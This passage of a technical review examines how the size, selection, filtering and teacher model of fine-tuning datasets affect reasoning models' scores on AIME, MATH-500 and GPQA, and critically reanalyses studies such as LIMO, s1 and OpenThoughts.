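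Yu and colleagues compared the standard loss for each token, $-\log p$, with a milder one, $-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the student gives the target token. The standard loss has a gradient $1/p$ times as large, a hundredfold difference for a token with a probability of 0.01. The milder loss did better on short, simple traces. When trained on long traces averaging about 9,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.4% in mathematics with the standard loss and 17.0% with the milder one, and its responses were about 14,000 tokens long with the standard loss and 29,000 with the milder one. Yu and colleagues attribute this to improbable but important tokens that the student failed to learn, including the ones that end a long trace.

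## A thousand chosen examples or a million

Student models can learn a good deal from a teacher's traces even when some of the traces are wrong. In early 2025, two teams each fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on only about 1,000 chosen examples. Both reported scores in competition mathematics that matched or beat those of models trained on sets many times larger, a claim known as "less is more". A third team soon replied that larger sets still give better results on hard questions. All three used the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME as a main test.

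### How the LIMO and s1 teams chose their examples

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) began with tens of millions of problems from competition archives and existing datasets. The team discarded every problem that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, also often failed. Balancing the topics left 817 problems. For each one, the team gathered solutions from official answers, human experts and several language models, and dropped those with wrong final answers. They read the rest and favoured solutions that spend more words on difficult steps, build up the key ideas gradually and check intermediate results often.

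For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted examples left 51,581. They then had two Qwen models attempt every question and dropped any that either model solved, which left 24,496. Finally, they repeatedly picked a topic at random and drew a question from it, favoring long traces, until they had 1,000 questions in 50 topics. These included 384 from sources they trusted enough to skip the filtering.

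The two sets differ in correctness, which matters for the argument about wrong traces. Ye and colleagues kept only solutions with correct answers, whereas an automatic grader judged 53.6% of the s1 answers correct. Muennighoff and colleagues left the wrong ones in because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

### The scores behind the claim

Ye and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 16.5% of the AIME questions before fine-tuning and 57.1% after training on the 817 examples. When they instead trained the model on OpenThoughts-114k, which contains 114,000 traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, it solved 50.2%. When they trained it on a random sample of 100,000 NuminaMath examples, it solved 6.5%, less than before fine-tuning.

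Muennighoff and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison, because they drew their small set from their large one. The model scored 50.0% after training on the chosen 1,000 examples and 53.3% after training on all 59,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13.3 points in favour of the small set to 20.0 points in favour of the large one, so the result does not show which set was better. Training took 7 GPU hours on the small set and 394 on the large one. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the same pool gave a score of 36.7%, which is four fewer correct answers than with the chosen 1,000.

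The best-known s1 score, 56.7%, was achieved with an intervention at test time. When the model is about to end its trace, the program suppresses the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which makes the model continue and sometimes correct itself. Doing this four times raised the score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two questions.

These results often appear as a single series. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025), which offers a theorem to reconcile the two camps, lists 16.5% with no examples, 50.2% with 114,000, 53.3% with 59,000 and 56.7% with 1,000. The first two figures come from Ye and colleagues. The other two come from Muennighoff and colleagues, who measured 26.7% for the same untrained model, and only the 56.7% includes the added "Wait". Without it, the model trained on 59,000 examples scores slightly higher than the one trained on 1,000.

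Other evaluators have retested the same models. One is the OpenThoughts project, which made the 114,000-example dataset and trained *OpenThinker-32B* on it. The project trained a successor, *OpenThinker2-32B*, on about a million examples. The table shows percentage scores on the 2024 AIME, without any added "Wait", listed by the team that ran each test.

| Training set | Examples | Ye and colleagues | Muennighoff and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | OpenThoughts |
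|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 | 26.7 | 14.6 | – |
| s1 | 1,000 | – | 50.0 | 35.8 | 36.0 |
| s1.1 (s1 questions, DeepSeek-R1 traces) | 1,000 | – | 56.7 | 56.3 | 64.7 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | – | 53.8 | 56.7 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 50.2 | – | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| OpenThoughts2-1M | 1,000,000 | – | – | 71.7 | 76.7 |

In both outside tests, the model trained on 114,000 examples beats LIMO by 9 to 10 points. Ye and colleagues trained their own copy on the same dataset, and it scored much lower than the original on MATH-500 (80.6% against 90.6%) and GPQA Diamond (42.9% against 61.6%). Their training settings or testing method may explain the gap. The outside results don't support the claim that 817 examples beat 114,000, but in the tests of Sun and colleagues, LIMO's 817 examples produced about four fifths of the improvement that the 114,000 did.

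Scores for a single model also vary considerably. The s1 model scored 50.0% in its developers' evaluation but about 36% elsewhere, a gap that Sun and colleagues attribute to the developers' reliance on a single run. OpenThoughts' later model page lists s1.1 at 59.3% instead of 64.7%.

### Harder questions and larger sets

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, asked which questions extra examples help with. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on sets of up to 20,000 traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for NuminaMath problems, all with correct answers, and sampled eight answers to each of 30 AIME questions. They sorted the questions by how well existing models did. Four were easy, and the model solved them more than half the time before fine-tuning. Ten were medium, and models with small training sets could usually solve them. Twelve were hard, and four were extremely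 hard, with nearly every model failing those four.

The table gives the scores in per cent. The updates follow from their settings of five epochs and 32 examples per batch.

| Examples | Updates | Medium | Hard | All 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 16 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 78 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 156 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 313 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 59.6 |
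| 5,000 | 781 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,563 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 3,125 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 63.8 |
| 114,000 (OpenThoughts) | – | 95.0 | 47.9 | 64.2 |
| 1,000,000 (OpenThoughts) | – | 97.5 | 64.6 | 71.7 |

A thousand traces are enough for the medium questions, and further examples barely change the score. On the hard questions, the score nearly doubles between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The extremely hard questions stay at or near zero whatever the size of the set. (Dohmatob and colleagues print 64.9% for the million-example model on hard questions, but the table of Sun and colleagues has 64.6%.)

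Sun and colleagues describe the growth on hard questions as logarithmic, which would mean that every tenfold increase in examples adds about the same amount to the score. The scores fit this only up to about 5,000 examples. Most of the hard-question scores come from 96 attempts, eight at each of twelve questions. The models trained on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 114,000 examples got 46, 50, 47 and 46 attempts right, and the million-example model got 62. OpenThoughts trained that model on different data, so its lead may not come from the number of examples alone.

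Sorting the questions by difficulty also puts small sets at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues used LIMO and s1.1, among other models, to define the categories, so a question on which those two did badly was likely to be classed as hard. That choice accounts for part of the gap between small and large sets on the hard questions. The scores on all 30 questions don't have this problem, and they rise by 11 points from 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

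Larger sets may help with hard questions by making each step more reliable. Sun and colleagues split one hard problem, about the tangents to a circle around a triangle, into four sub-questions. LIMO answered them correctly in 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of attempts. If the steps were independent, it would get all four right 19% of the time, and it solved the full problem in 12.5% of attempts. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, answered the first three correctly every time and the last in 87.5% of attempts, and it solved the full problem in 75%. The small-set models could often solve a question at least once, but not consistently. After training on 1,000 traces, the model solved 86.7% of the AIME questions in at least one of 32 attempts, but its average accuracy was 55.7%. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that distillation mainly improves consistency.

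Sun and colleagues also tested whether careful selection can make up for a smaller training set. They used a text-similarity model to find about 1,000 training problems that most resembled the hard AIME questions, which gives the chosen set an unfair advantage. Training on it gave a score of 33.6% on those questions, compared with 28.4% for 1,000 mixed-topic examples and 38.5% for 2,000. Over all 30 questions, the mixed 1,000 did about as well as the carefully chosen LIMO and s1.1 sets (55.7% against 53.8% and 56.3%).

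This seems to contradict the s1 experiment, in which chosen examples beat random ones by 13 points, but Sun and colleagues' mixed set had already gone through some selection. Every trace came from DeepSeek-R1, reached the right answer and was in the group they label long. The s1 pool still contained easy questions and short traces, so there was more for selection to remove.

### What changes along with the number of examples

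These comparisons differ in more than size, and the choice of teacher has the clearest effect. Muennighoff and colleagues made s1.1 by replacing s1's Gemini traces with DeepSeek-R1 traces for the same 1,000 questions. In tests by Sun and colleagues, this raised the score from 35.8% to 56.3%, nearly twice the gain they got by going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The share of traces with correct answers also rose, from 53.6% to 63.0%, so the improvement could come from the new teacher's style, its accuracy, or both.

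The source of the problems matters too. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the model on three sets of 500 problems, all with DeepSeek-R1 solutions: easy problems from MATH, harder ones from MATH, and past AIME questions. The choice of problems alone changed the 2024 AIME score by 16 points. The model trained on AIME questions did best, with 51.5%. Its training problems had the same format as the test, but it also did best on MATH-500, with 91.2%, so the benefit went beyond format.

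The effect of trace length is harder to isolate. Sun and colleagues found that training on the 1,000 shortest traces gave lower scores on medium questions than training on 1,000 random or long ones. Ye and colleagues collected five solutions of different quality for each of 500 problems, and training on the best gave about 15 points more on the AIME than training on the worst. The best solutions explained more and checked their work, which made them longer, so the gap may reflect length as much as quality. Long traces also mean that a set with few examples can contain many tokens. The 109 geometry questions in s1 average about 5,100 tokens each.

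The number of training steps also changes with the size of the set. Sun and colleagues' model received 100 times as many updates on 10,000 examples as on 100. Their 100-example model did worse than the model before fine-tuning, but it had only 16 updates, so training longer on the same examples might have given a different result. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* reports a different schedule for the 114,000-example model, with three epochs, traces of up to 16,000 tokens, and 2,880 GPU hours.

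A clean comparison would draw sets of different sizes from one pool, with the same teacher, mix of problems and distribution of trace lengths. It would train on each set for an equal number of epochs and again for an equal number of updates, because equal epochs give larger sets more updates and equal updates give smaller sets more passes through the data. It would also repeat each run several times and use far more than 30 test questions. The s1 sets of 1,000 and 59,000 examples share a pool and a teacher, but the small set favours hard problems and long traces, and training on the large set took 56 times as much computing.

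The experiments in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) come closer. They train three newer base models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on sets of 200 to 51,200 examples for between 1 and 256 epochs. Each update uses one example and no run can exceed 51,200 updates, so a model can see 51,200 examples once, 6,400 examples eight times or 200 examples 256 times. Repeating a smaller set beat adding new examples on a test suite of the 2024 and 2025 AIME and GPQA. This finding applies to a fixed number of updates, and new examples might still help a developer with time for more.

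### A lightly filtered set against LIMO

Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, tested how much of LIMO's laborious filtering was necessary. They compared the LIMO set with 1,000 mathematics examples drawn at random from over a million OpenThoughts examples. Their only filter required each response to contain the words "final answer" and a boxed result. They trained eight models on each set, with 240 updates of 48 examples. The table gives scores for six of the models, in per cent. The AIME columns average the 2024 and 2025 exams.

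| Model | MATH-500, LIMO | MATH-500, lightly filtered | AIME, LIMO | AIME, lightly filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8 | 44.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 69.4 | 42.8 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.4 | 84.4 | 53.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 92.0 | 94.8 | 50.5 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.8 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 48.3 |

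With small models, LIMO does clearly better on MATH-500, the easier test. On the AIME, the smallest models solve so few problems that neither set has a meaningful lead. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the lightly filtered set scores 6 points higher on the AIME, while with the DeepSeek 32B model, LIMO is far ahead. However, Huang and Guo report the same four scores for the DeepSeek model before fine-tuning and after training on the lightly filtered set, so this row may not measure the set's effect at all.

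Their largest gains came from putting a persona, a short invented character description, in front of each question. Some personas were relevant to the question and others were not, such as a jazz saxophonist who refuses to own a calculator. With personas in both training and testing, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reached 76.7% on the 2024 AIME and 70.0% on the 2025 AIME after training on the lightly filtered set, compared with 63.3% and 53.3% for the best LIMO result. These are the best of 16 combinations of training and test personas, which Huang and Guo picked by test score, so the scores overstate what a developer could expect. When personas appeared in training but not in testing, the lightly filtered set gave only 33% to 43% on the 2024 AIME, well below the 64% without personas.

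Huang and Guo call the data low quality because it was only lightly filtered, but the traces may still be good. QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, wrote them, whereas the LIMO solutions came from a mixture of people and models. Part of the advantage on hard questions may therefore come from the teacher model, as it did with s1.1.

Huang and Guo also enlarged the lightly filtered set from 1,000 to 15,000 examples from the same source. The average score over the four tests and all persona combinations fell from 69.5% to 58.6%, the 15% relative drop they report. Without personas, it fell from 68.8% to 59.6%. They suggest that more of the same data teaches shortcuts more firmly. A simpler explanation is the number of training steps. They report 240 updates of 48 examples for all models, or 11,520 examples in total. That is more than eleven passes through the 1,000 examples, but only about three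 quarters of one pass through the 15,000. If the larger run followed the same settings, the comparison was between many repetitions of a small set and one incomplete pass through a larger one, and the result agrees with the finding that repetition beats new examples under a fixed budget.

### What the base model must already know

To explain their result, Ye and colleagues hypothesize that if pretraining has given a model the necessary knowledge, a few good demonstrations are enough to make it use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues offer much the same explanation. If they are right, small training sets will fail on a model that lacks the knowledge.

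Ye and colleagues checked this by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This model has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but was pretrained on weaker mathematical and programming data. It scored 10.0% on the AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. They trained the older model only on the 817 examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether 100,000 examples would have closed the gap.

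Huang and Guo's results point the same way, since Llama-3.1-8B scored only 3.3% on the AIME after training on LIMO. Their DeepSeek models of similar size did much better, but DeepSeek had already trained these distilled models on about 800,000 examples, so their total training set was large even before the thousand new ones. In reinforcement learning, Rahman and colleagues found that Llama models needed more problems to keep improving in mathematics, while Qwen models did about as well with few.

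*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports a more extreme experiment. Instead of adjusting a model's billions of parameters, the method uses reinforcement learning to train a tiny add-on, and as few as 13 parameters were enough to learn GSM8K word problems. Thirteen numbers can't store much mathematics, so the model must have had most of the ability already. Such tiny updates worked much better on Qwen2.5 models than on Llama 3 models. The tests cover only mathematics.

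*ZeroHero* (2026) studied the opposite case, in which agents with 5 to 50 million parameters had no pretraining and learned only from demonstrations of the tasks. In a simulated household, where the agent must notice ambiguous instructions and ask about them, an agent with 10 million parameters completed 5.2% of tasks after the smallest set of demonstrations, 7.5% after a set of 8,020 steps, and 67.2% after the largest. In a simulated web shop, success rose from 0.8–3.4% to 49.6–58.0%. The comparison is loose because these agents are roughly 600 to 6,000 times smaller than the models in the LIMO and s1 experiments, but they had to learn every skill from the examples, and a small set taught them very little.

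### Newer models and other subjects

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough, and that the structure and quality of the data matter more than its size. This fits the results on medium AIME questions better than those on hard ones, where Sun and colleagues' model kept improving up to about 5,000 examples.

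Outside mathematics, *LIMI* (2025) reports a similar result for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. After training on 78 demonstrations of programming and research work, a model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of such tasks, and beat models trained on sets up to 128 times larger (about 10,000 examples). Unless those examples came from the same kind of work and the same teacher, the comparison has the same weaknesses as LIMO's comparison with OpenThoughts-114k. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to software engineering across models of different sizes, provided the base model already understands code and tool use.

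*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends using up new examples from a specialised field before repeating old ones, which is the reverse of the advice from the repetition experiments. Its experiments used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and data from two such fields, leasing and security. Tripling the examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss on held-out text by about 20% for leasing and 8% for security, and these percentages were almost the same for all three model sizes.

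The two sets of experiments measured different things, and a lower loss on reference answers doesn't necessarily mean that the model solves more problems. The leasing and security runs also lasted one epoch at eight examples per update, so tripling the examples tripled the updates from 625 to 1,875. A run of three epochs on the 5,000 examples would have shown how much of the improvement came from the added examples.

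## Automatic selection and filtering of reasoning examples

A set of a million traces is too large to read by hand, so the makers of large sets use programs to choose problems and discard weak answers. For the OpenThoughts project, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested these choices one at a time in more than 1,000 experiments, reported in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*. For each option, they built a set of 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it. Every run used five epochs with a batch size of 128, or about 1,230 updates, so set size and training length stayed constant, unlike in most comparisons of small and large sets.

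The team tested each trained model on three mathematics tests (AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500), three sets of programming-contest problems and two science tests (GPQA Diamond and JEEBench, which is drawn from an Indian engineering entrance exam). They carried the option with the highest average over all eight into the next step. DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning traces in every step except the last, which compared teacher models. The table gives percentage scores on the tests that match the subject of the training data.

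| Step | Options compared | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 46.3 | 17.3 | 29.3 |
| Find problems | best source / worst source | 58.8 / 38.6 | 27.5 / 2.2 | 45.3 / 21.1 |
| Mix sources | best one or two / top sixteen | 60.1 / 50.3 | 27.3 / 20.8 | 44.8 / 40.3 |
| Filter problems | chosen filter / random choice | 66.0 / 56.6 | 27.7 / 28.6 | 50.9 / 44.6 |
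| Sample answers | sixteen per problem / one | 63.6 / 66.0 | 25.9 / 26.5 | 49.7 / 47.5 |
| Check answers | GPT-4o-mini's verdict / random choice | 61.4 / 64.8 | 25.5 / 25.1 | 46.4 / 48.8 |
| Choose a teacher | QwQ-32B / DeepSeek-R1 | 71.6 / 64.8 | 29.5 / 27.2 | 48.0 / 49.0 |

### Finding and mixing sources

Guha and colleagues gathered problems from about 60 collections, including contest archives, question-and-answer forums, textbook extracts and problems invented by language models. DeepSeek-R1 answered 31,600 questions from each, with repeats where a collection was too small. The choice of collection alone changed the score by 20 points in mathematics, 25 in programming and 24 in science. In each subject, the model trained on the worst collection scored lower than it had before training.

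Whether people or models wrote the problems does not predict how well a collection works, and neither does its size. In mathematics, problems written by a language model gave a score of 58.8%, and NuminaMath, which consists largely of contest problems, gave 58.5%. One existing dataset of 268,000 examples gave an average of 26.9% over a slightly different group of tests, while 31,600 examples from a forum where programmers compete to write the shortest program gave 37.3%.

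The team then mixed the best one, two, four, eight or sixteen sources in equal parts, always with 31,600 examples in total. In programming, the average score over all eight tests was 41.3% with two sources, 37.0% with eight sources and 36.4% with sixteen. In science, it fell from 33.7% with two sources to 30.8% with sixteen. The pattern was less regular in mathematics, where a single source did best (37.6%) but eight did better than two (35.8% against 34.3%).

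The decline may come from falling average quality rather than variety, because the sources are added from best to worst. Training on each of the sixteen best programming sources alone gives an average score of 35.3%, and training on a mixture of all sixteen gives 36.4%. For mathematics, the figures are 34.6% and 33.8%. The mixtures score about the same as their sources do on average, so variety itself has little effect.

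Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Klear-Reasoner*, a report on an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They followed the OpenThoughts ranking of sources and again used 31,600 examples, picking each set with an algorithm that keeps adding the example least like those already chosen. With mathematics data, the AIME 2024 score fell from 40.8% with one source to 37.7% with two, 34.0% with six and 29.4% with eight, then rose to 30.4% with ten. With programming data, two sources gave the highest LiveCodeBench score (27.2%), and six did worse than one (25.2% against 26.5%).

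Su and colleagues attribute the result to noise in the weaker sources and conflicts between reasoning styles. They reused an existing ranking of the sources, so their experiment confirms that the ranking also holds for another student model but, like the earlier experiment, doesn't separate the effects of quality and variety. Testing a mixture of several equally good sources would separate them.

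### Filtering problems and sampling more answers

A good source may contain millions of problems, so the next step is to select among them. One filter uses a language model to rate the difficulty of each problem and keeps the hardest. Another has a model answer each problem and keeps the problems with the longest answers. Guha and colleagues also tried statistical filters that need less compute, such as fastText, a small classifier trained on sample texts to recognize which problems to keep.

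Selecting the problems to which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the longest answers worked best in mathematics and science. Compared with random selection, it raised the mathematics score by 9.4 points and the science score by 6.3 points. In mathematics, the best fastText filter averaged 35.6% over all eight tests, compared with 35.2% for random selection.

Selecting programming problems by difficulty rating gave the highest average score, 43.0%, against 39.7% for random selection. The whole gain came from mathematics and science, as the model did slightly worse on the programming tests than with random problems. Such gains can disappear when the training set mixes subjects. Models trained on two different programming sets scored 47.3% and 36.7% on GPQA Diamond, but both scored 52.7% when the team added the same science examples to each set. Since the team chose every option by its average over all subjects,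 it may have based some choices on an advantage that disappeared in the final dataset.

A developer can also get more examples by asking the teacher for several answers to each problem. With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, a model trained on sixteen answers to each of 1,975 problems scored 2.4 points lower in mathematics, 0.6 lower in programming and 2.2 higher in science than a model trained on one answer per problem. Removing duplicate problems made no consistent difference either.

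Guha and colleagues nevertheless list repeated sampling among their main findings. It helps because it enlarges a source sixteenfold without new problems, and larger sets give higher scores. The fixed-size result matches what Yu and colleagues found when they varied the number of distinct problems.

### Checking answers

To compare answer filters, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and sampled 31,600 of the answers that passed. They compared models trained on these samples with models trained on a random half of the answers and on all 63,200. In mathematics, the model trained on the random half averaged 41.6% over the eight tests, and every filter did worse. The filters included keeping the answers that agree with the majority of attempts (41.0%), keeping the shortest (41.1%) and asking GPT-4o-mini whether each answer is correct (40.0%). In programming, filtering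 with fastText beat the random half by 2.5 points, and in science, keeping the longest answers beat it by 1.0. Training on all the answers matched or beat the best filter in all three subjects, so the team did not filter answers for the final dataset.

Differences of two or three points between filters are hard to interpret here, because the reported standard errors measure variation across repeated tests of a model, not across repeated training runs. The main text also gives a programming score of 27.2% for the students of DeepSeek-R1, while the appendix gives 19.2%. That difference of eight points is larger than most of the differences between filters.

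The result is also weak evidence about how a reliable check would perform, since GPT-4o-mini gave its verdict without an answer key. In two further tests, filtering with a check led to lower scores. In the first, GPT-4o-mini wrote tests for Python solutions, and the team kept only the solutions that passed. The model trained on 16,000 of these examples scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5% for a random 16,000. In the second, Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, replaced the language model that had judged the answers in OpenThoughts-114k. This cut the set from 114,000 examples to 83,000, and the score on AIME 2025 fell from 44.0% to 22.7%. Math-Verify may have rejected many good answers because it could not read them. Scoring has a similar problem, since the model with 44.0% scored only 31.3% when another program extracted its answers.

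An appendix compares the original OpenThinker models, which trained on checked answers, with copies that trained on the unchecked version of the same dataset. Scores are percentages averaged over the eight tests.

| Student | Checked answers | Unchecked answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5 | 62.1 |

Checking may therefore hurt a small model and help a large one. This pattern is uncertain for the reason given above, and it conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues, in which correct traces helped the smallest student most.

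Su and colleagues found that the benefit of removing incorrect traces depends on how hard the problems are. Using a mathematics dataset with correctness labels, they compared training on correct traces alone with training on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. On easy problems, the correct traces gave 45.0% on AIME 2024 and the mixture gave 40.2%. On hard problems, the correct traces gave 45.6% and the mixture gave 47.3%. They suggest that wrong attempts at hard problems help the model tell valid reasoning from invalid, and since 88% of their own data counts as hard, they trained on all of it. The evidence that incorrect traces help is thin, because 1.7 points on the AIME is half a question. On AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, scores from the two kinds of data differed by about one point or less at both difficulty levels.

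### Choosing the teacher

Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher raised the students' mathematics score by 6.8 points and their programming score by 2.3, but lowered their science score by 1.0. R1 itself beats QwQ by 8 to 23 points on three of the programming and science tests, so Guha and colleagues conclude that a weaker model can be the better teacher. But in mathematics, where QwQ helped students most, it equals or slightly beats R1 on all three tests (78.3% against 76.0% on AIME 2024).

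The students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored 0.5% in programming. Phi often leaves out the tags that mark code, and the scoring program counts answers without them as wrong. The students probably learned to omit the tags too, so their low score may reflect formatting errors rather than poor reasoning.

Su and colleagues ranked the teachers differently using problems from the OpenThoughts3 dataset. R1's students beat QwQ's on AIME 2024 (67.7% against 62.7%) and LiveCodeBench (50.9% against 44.4%), but not on AIME 2025 (50.0% against 53.1%). Students of a later version of R1 beat both groups on all three tests. The two studies used different student models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B-Base, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement.

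### From 17,000 to 1.2 million examples

The OpenThoughts project has released four versions of its data, and Guha and colleagues report scores for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on each.

| Version | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | – |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | more problems from the same kinds of source |
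| OpenThoughts2 | 1,000,000 | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | new sources, chosen after a test of 26; some answers unchecked |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1,200,000 | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | QwQ-32B as teacher, filtered problems, 16 answers per problem, no answer checks |

Dataset size explains only part of this improvement. The increase from 17,000 to 114,000 examples comes closest to isolating the effect of size, since both versions use R1 as the teacher and draw on similar sources. Between the last two versions, the dataset grew by only a fifth but the AIME 2025 score rose by 14.6 points, so most of that gain must come from the new recipe. Fine-tuning on the first version did not raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's AIME 2024 score above its original 15.0%.

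The effect of dataset size is easier to see within one recipe. The same model scored 54.3% on AIME 2024 after training on a random 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, and 69.0% after training on all 1.2 million. Its score rose only from 89.0% to 90.0% on MATH-500 and from 51.0% to 53.7% on GPQA Diamond. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that extra examples help mainly with harder questions, although the larger run also made about twelve times as many updates.

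Large sets also help a weaker base model. When Huang and Guo trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 817 LIMO examples, it scored 3.3% on the AIME and 58.8% on MATH-500. Trained instead on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, it averaged 33.7% over the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and scored 83.8% on MATH-500. These scores suggest that many good examples can replace much of the prior knowledge that a small set such as LIMO depends on.

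### What ratings and answer length measure

Filters meant to find informative examples use measures that are easier to compute, such as difficulty ratings. The OpenThoughts difficulty rating for mathematics runs from 1, for beginners' exercises, to 10, for the hardest problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Guha and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings against DeepSeek-R1's results. R1 solved more than 75% of the problems at level 1 and less than 57% at level 10. The ratings therefore only roughly separate problems that are easy for R1 from those that are hard for it. They also don't account for which student model will train on the problems.

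Using answer length as a proxy for difficulty assumes that harder problems need more steps. But models also tend to write longer answers when they fail to solve a problem. On AIME 2024, *OpenThinker-7B*'s correct answers averaged about 9,000 tokens and its wrong answers 19,500. Keeping the longest of several answers to the same problem therefore tends to select wrong ones.

The length filter's results also depend heavily on which model writes the answers. The filter gave the best mathematics score, 66.0%, with GPT-4.1-mini, but only 10.2% with GPT-4o-mini, far below the 46.3% that the student scored before any training. One possible cause is that GPT-4o-mini writes its longest answers when it repeats itself on garbled or unsolvable problems, so the filter selected those answers. The filter caused no such drop in programming or science, so testing it only in science would not have revealed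 the problem.

Selecting for length may also work because long traces seem to be valuable in themselves, regardless of difficulty. Guha and colleagues started with 12,000 OpenThoughts3 examples averaging 11,600 tokens. When they removed every trace longer than 8,192 tokens, the student's average over four tests fell from 51.4% to 42.3%. Removing traces longer than 2,048 tokens lowered it to 34.2%. These cuts also shrank the set, which accounts for some of the loss.

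### The loss on the first hundred tokens

The student's own loss can measure difficulty without a second model. However, the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* points out that hard steps and meaningless text both have a high loss. Some of the methods it reviews train only on the tokens with the highest loss, while another gives high-loss tokens less weight. The latter method weights each token in proportion to $\exp(-\ell/\tau)$, where $\ell$ is the token's loss and $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch, so a token with five times the median loss gets about 1/55 the weight of a median one.

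Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, avoid most of the noise by using only the opening of each trace. A reasoning model usually begins by restating the problem, which takes 95 tokens on average in their medical data. They argue that this passage is harder to predict when the problem is hard, but that a pretrained model's loss doesn't show the difference. They therefore add enough random noise to the model's parameters to raise the loss two- to threefold, and expect the loss to rise most on hard problems.

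1. Compute the noisy model's loss on the first 100 tokens of every trace. Within each source, split the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and discard the low-loss group.
2. Divide the budget of $N$ examples among the sources. Source $s$ gets a share proportional to $\exp(d_s)$, where $d_s=\sqrt{d_s^{in}\,d_s^{br}}$. Here $d_s^{in}$ is the average loss of its remaining examples under noise, and $d_s^{br}$ is the average rise in loss that the noise caused. If two sources have $d_s$ of 2 and 1, they supply 73% and 27% of the set.
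3. Take a copy of the model that has already been through fine-tuning, and find the direction in which fine-tuning moved its parameters. Make eight further copies that lie progressively farther from the original model in that direction. Record each example's loss on its first 1,000 tokens under all eight, and group the examples whose eight losses are similar.
4. From each group, keep the four examples whose loss rises most between the first copy and the last.

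The grouping guards against redundancy, since examples with similar losses should push the parameters in similar directions. Jin and colleagues offer a theorem for this, but it guarantees little, so the case for the method rests on its results. If $G$ is the largest possible size of the difference between two examples' gradients, the gradients can differ by at most $G$ along the fine-tuning direction, whatever the losses. For two examples with identical losses under all eight copies, the theorem lowers that limit only to about $0.71\,G$ plus a term for curvature.

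One study selected 1,000 examples from M23K, a set of 23,493 medical multiple-choice questions with DeepSeek-R1 traces, and tested the fine-tuned models on ten medical benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 57.7% after training on this selection, 56.6% after training on examples selected using language-model ratings, and 55.1% after training on a random selection. Training on 250 examples chosen by the study's method worked about as well as training on 2,000 random ones (55.9% against 55.7%).

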